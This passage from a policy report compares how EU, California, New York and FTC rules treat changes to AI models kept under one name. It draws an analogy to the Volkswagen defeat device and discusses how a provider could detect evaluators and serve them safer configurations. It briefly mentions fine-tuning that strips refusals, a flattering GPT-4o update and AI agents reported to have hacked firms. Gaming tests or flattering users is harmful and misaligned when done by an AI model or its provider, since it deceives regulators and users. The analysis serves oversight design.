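| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Commercial claims and omissions | One that makes a claim misleading | Nobody in particular |

### What counts as one model in EU law

The AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ calculations to train and can generate language, images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. The provider of such a model must also assess and reduce that risk.

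Every provider has to keep two sets of documents up to date, with some exemptions for open-source models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, one set is for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The other goes to companies that build the model into their own products, and covers its capabilities, limitations and technical requirements. People who only use a chatbot receive neither set. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the Act's separate transparency rules require chatbots to tell people they are dealing with AI. Those rules don't require chatbots to disclose which model is answering.

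Under the guidelines, a model begins with the large pre-training run that gives it its general abilities, and everything the provider does to it afterwards is part of the same model. In EU law, GPT-4o therefore remained one model through all its personality updates, including the one that made it flatter users. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are also one model, despite their two names. V4.1 Flash, however, would be a new model even though DeepSeek serves it under the old name deepseek-v4-flash, because it has a new architecture and so presumably had its own pre-training run.

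Under this definition, a provider cannot escape its duties by calling a change a minor update, because it must keep the documents current and assess systemic risk throughout the model's life. But the definition also means that no update by the original provider, however large, counts as a new model.

A different test applies when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold is 10²⁶. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that computation, so the test is a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has studied measuring the change in behaviour directly instead. The guidelines don't bind providers or courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle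 what the Act means.

### Model reports under the Code of Practice

Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. Its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, but it comes closer than any other rule here to regulating configurations. Under the chapter's glossary, one model can have many versions, for instance with different tools or safeguards. Before release, a signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report that describes the versions on the market, how their safeguards and risks differ, and the system prompt.

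The report must also explain why the model's risks are acceptable and name the conditions under which that justification would fail. The provider must update the report if something materially undermines the justification, such as further training, new tools or a change in how people use the model. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and the new report before releasing the change. It must then give the AI Office access to the report within five business days. A provider acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim report.

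Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or another exception applies. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog. Signatories publish only a summary, and only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. They can leave out commercially sensitive details.

The Code's main limitation for ordinary users is its focus on systemic risk. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Public mental health appears only in a longer list of examples to consider, so a change that made a model much worse at handling conversations about self-harm might not require a new report. The provider is also the first to judge whether its own justification still holds.

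### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, test a model, and order its provider to restrict or withdraw it. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance.

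A regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 sets out the technical means providers must use to give the Commission access for such tests, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can bring in independent experts. But to learn what customers get, the testers would also need ordinary accounts that the provider can't recognise.

The Commission's reported inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic concerns a separate matter, AI agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

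The AI Act will be stricter about systems for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Providers will have to assess whether a system complies with the rules before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Mayer Brown reports that these rules have been postponed and won't apply to recruitment until 2 December 2027. Until then, they offer little help to an employer whose recruitment software is in an A/B test. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

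### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). A system card can serve as this report. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, such as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

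California's SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide what counts, which gives them considerable freedom but lets outsiders hold them to their own criteria. An older California law about training data, mentioned in SB 53's opening summary, does include a definition, which covers any update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. A court might borrow that definition, but the older law regulates systems and services, while SB 53 regulates frontier models.

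SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. If a system card correctly described a safeguard in June and the company removed the safeguard in July, it is unclear whether leaving the card online counts as making a false statement.

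California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that makes $20 billion a year. The EU's maximum fine for the same company, at 3% of annual revenue, would be $600 million. Penalties for several violations in California would add up, but the state's law doesn't specify whether a misleading card counts as one violation or as one for each reader.

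New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed amendments in March 2026 that bring it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Penalties are also capped at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. An important difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, which could clarify questions California left open.

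Both state laws face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers have to prepare for both laws unless a court or Congress intervenes.

### The Federal Trade Commission's test for deception

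The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a much older and broader law, which bans deceptive commercial practices in almost every industry. Under the policy it adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The company makes a claim, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
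3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It normally presumes that an explicit claim about a product is material, and it doesn't accept that fine print corrects a misleading headline.

Selling a cheap model under the name of an expensive one would almost certainly fail this test. For subtler differences, the result depends largely on what a reasonable customer understands the name to mean. Someone who pays for "GPT-6" probably expects OpenAI to improve it occasionally, and wouldn't be misled by a faster server or a small change in tone. A developer who pays for a snapshot that the provider describes as fixed has a much stronger complaint if the weights change. A published claim such as "we never reduce quality because of demand" is even easier to enforce, because the FTC can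 compare it with what the company did.

The FTC Act doesn't require anyone to publish a system card or a changelog. A provider that promises little therefore faces less legal risk under it than one that makes detailed promises and breaks one. This could discourage disclosure, although leaving out something important can also be deceptive.

### Three changes under one name

Suppose Northlight, the fictional provider of N-4, is large enough to fall under all these rules and has signed the EU's Code. It makes three changes but keeps the name N-4.

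Northlight starts by testing a new system prompt on 2% of its users. Under the AI Act, N-4 is still the same model. Under the Code, whether Northlight needs a new risk assessment depends on the prompt. An instruction to write shorter answers would hardly affect the risk of a large cyberattack, so it wouldn't require one. If the prompt told N-4 to be more helpful with borderline questions about pathogens, Northlight would probably have to complete a new assessment before the test began. The Code has no exception for small groups, and 2% of Northlight's 500 million users is 10 million people. The Code also requires the Model Report to include "the system prompt", but doesn't specify whether this means every experimental one.

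In California, Northlight could argue that a prompt doesn't modify the model, because SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training. The FTC would look at what Northlight had told its customers. Suppose Northlight advertises that N-4 responds appropriately in 96% of conversations about self-harm, and the new prompt lowers this to 60% for users in the test. The average across all users would still be about 95%, close to the advertised figure, even though the claim would be badly wrong for the users in the test. Whether the FTC would call that deceptive is uncertain, but Northlight would be in a weak position if it knew about the drop and continued the test.

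Next, Northlight removes a cybersecurity classifier for vetted customers. This is the clearest case under the Code, which counts the result as another version of the same model because its safeguards differ. Northlight must describe the version and its risks to the AI Office. It doesn't necessarily have to treat the change as dangerous, since the Code lists access for vetted users as a way to reduce risk. But if its earlier justification relied on the classifier applying to every user, Northlight would need a new justification before giving any customer access to the new version.

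Removing a separate classifier for vetted customers may not make N-4 a "substantially modified" model under SB 53. The ban on misleading statements is more likely to matter. The statement "N-4 blocks requests to write exploits" would no longer be true unless the provider added an exception for customers it has vetted. The FTC would have little reason to act on behalf of those customers, who know the classifier has been removed. An insurer that relied on the old statement would probably look to its contract or to the general law of misrepresentation.

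Finally, Northlight serves new weights in one country. If the country is Germany and Northlight made the weights by fine-tuning N-4, EU law treats them as the same model as N-4. Northlight must update its documents and describe the new version to the AI Office, and it needs a full assessment first if the change undermines its safety case. If Northlight trained the weights from scratch, they are a new model with its own duties, even though German users see no new name. If a German partner did the fine-tuning on its own behalf, the partner becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning exceeds the one-third threshold.

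The answer is less certain if the country is Brazil. EU duties depend on making a model available on the EU market, so Northlight might not have to report a version that Europeans can't use. SB 53 refers to deploying a model to third parties without clearly limiting this to people in California. New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. N-4 operates there, but the Brazilian version might not, and it isn't clear whether "models" refers to N-4 as a whole or to each version.

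The FTC can act on behalf of foreign consumers if important parts of the deception took place in the United States. If Northlight's staff in California promoted the Brazilian version with test results from the American weights, the agency could have a case. Brazilian consumer law would apply as well. It is harder to say whether the name N-4 alone promises the same weights in every country, and the answer probably depends on what else Northlight told its customers.

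### Cars that must match the tested design

A provider can serve a configuration that differs considerably from the one that was tested without breaking any of these rules. American law is much stricter about cars. Under the Clean Air Act, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling a new model. It submits test results and a description of the design, and the cars it sells must match that description in all material respects. It can change the design during production, but must tell the agency about changes that could affect emissions.

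Modern engines adjust themselves to temperature, speed and other conditions, so cars also vary in use. The manufacturer must list and justify every device, including software, that alters the emission controls in response to such conditions. A "defeat device" makes the controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect. The law bans these devices, except in cases such as protecting the engine from damage.

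From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and the length of the drive. The emission controls worked fully during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with measuring equipment, and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a recall that didn't fix the excess emissions. It admitted using the software in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel cars without an explanation. In 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

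The FTC also sued Volkswagen for advertising "clean diesel". That case didn't depend on the technical definition of a defeat device, because the advertisements were deceptive by the ordinary test. The resulting settlement gave owners billions of dollars. A 2021 Supreme Court decision has since made it harder for the FTC to obtain refunds in this way, so the customers of a dishonest AI provider might not recover as much.

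### What carries over to AI services

The ban on cheating in tests carries over best to AI. An AI provider could recognise an evaluator's account or a well-known set of test questions, and respond with a safer configuration than ordinary customers get. A rule against this could still allow A/B tests that assign configurations at random. It could require that an evaluator have the same chance of getting each configuration as a customer with the same plan, country and request.

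A product can have a legitimate reason to recognise a test. Some cars have to detect a test bench because their stability control would otherwise react to only two wheels turning. Similarly, AI evaluators often need a version without safeguards to measure what a model can do, and the provider only has to state which version the evaluators used. Anthropic's hidden safeguard in Fable 5 wasn't a defeat device in this sense either, because it applied to both evaluators and customers and the system card described it.

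As an equivalent of the manufacturer's list of devices, an AI provider could also give a regulator a confidential list of the classifiers, routing rules and account permissions that change a model's answers, with a reason for each. The Code's description of versions is a step towards this, but only for differences that are relevant to systemic risk. The equivalent of road tests would be tests run from ordinary accounts without the provider's knowledge.

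Requiring approval before every change, as with cars, would work badly for AI systems. A car's design stays much the same for a year, while an AI provider may change a prompt or classifier several times a week, often to fix a fault. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. If a regulator had taken a month to approve the replacement, users would have kept the flattering version until then. Regulators could instead approve a range of changes in advance, or let the provider make a change immediately and report it within a few days.

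Emissions are also easier to measure than a language model's safety. The limit for nitrogen oxides on most of Volkswagen's affected cars was 0.07 grams per mile, and anyone with the right equipment could check whether a car met it. No single number measures whether a language model is safe, so "matches in all material respects" would be much harder to apply. A regulator would have to choose which tests matter and how large a difference to tolerate.

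Some differences between the configurations users get protect those users, which is rarely true of differences between two cars of the same model. Requiring the same configuration for everyone would either end the stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers or impose it on adults. It would also prevent providers from giving vetted security teams special access.

A more workable rule would let providers strengthen a safeguard immediately but require them to assess the risk before weakening one. Even this rule can be hard to apply. For example, Fable 5's retrained cybersecurity classifier stopped more attacks but also interrupted more ordinary debugging. A regulator concerned only with misuse would call this a stronger safeguard, but it could leave software less safe by interrupting programmers who are trying to repair vulnerable systems.
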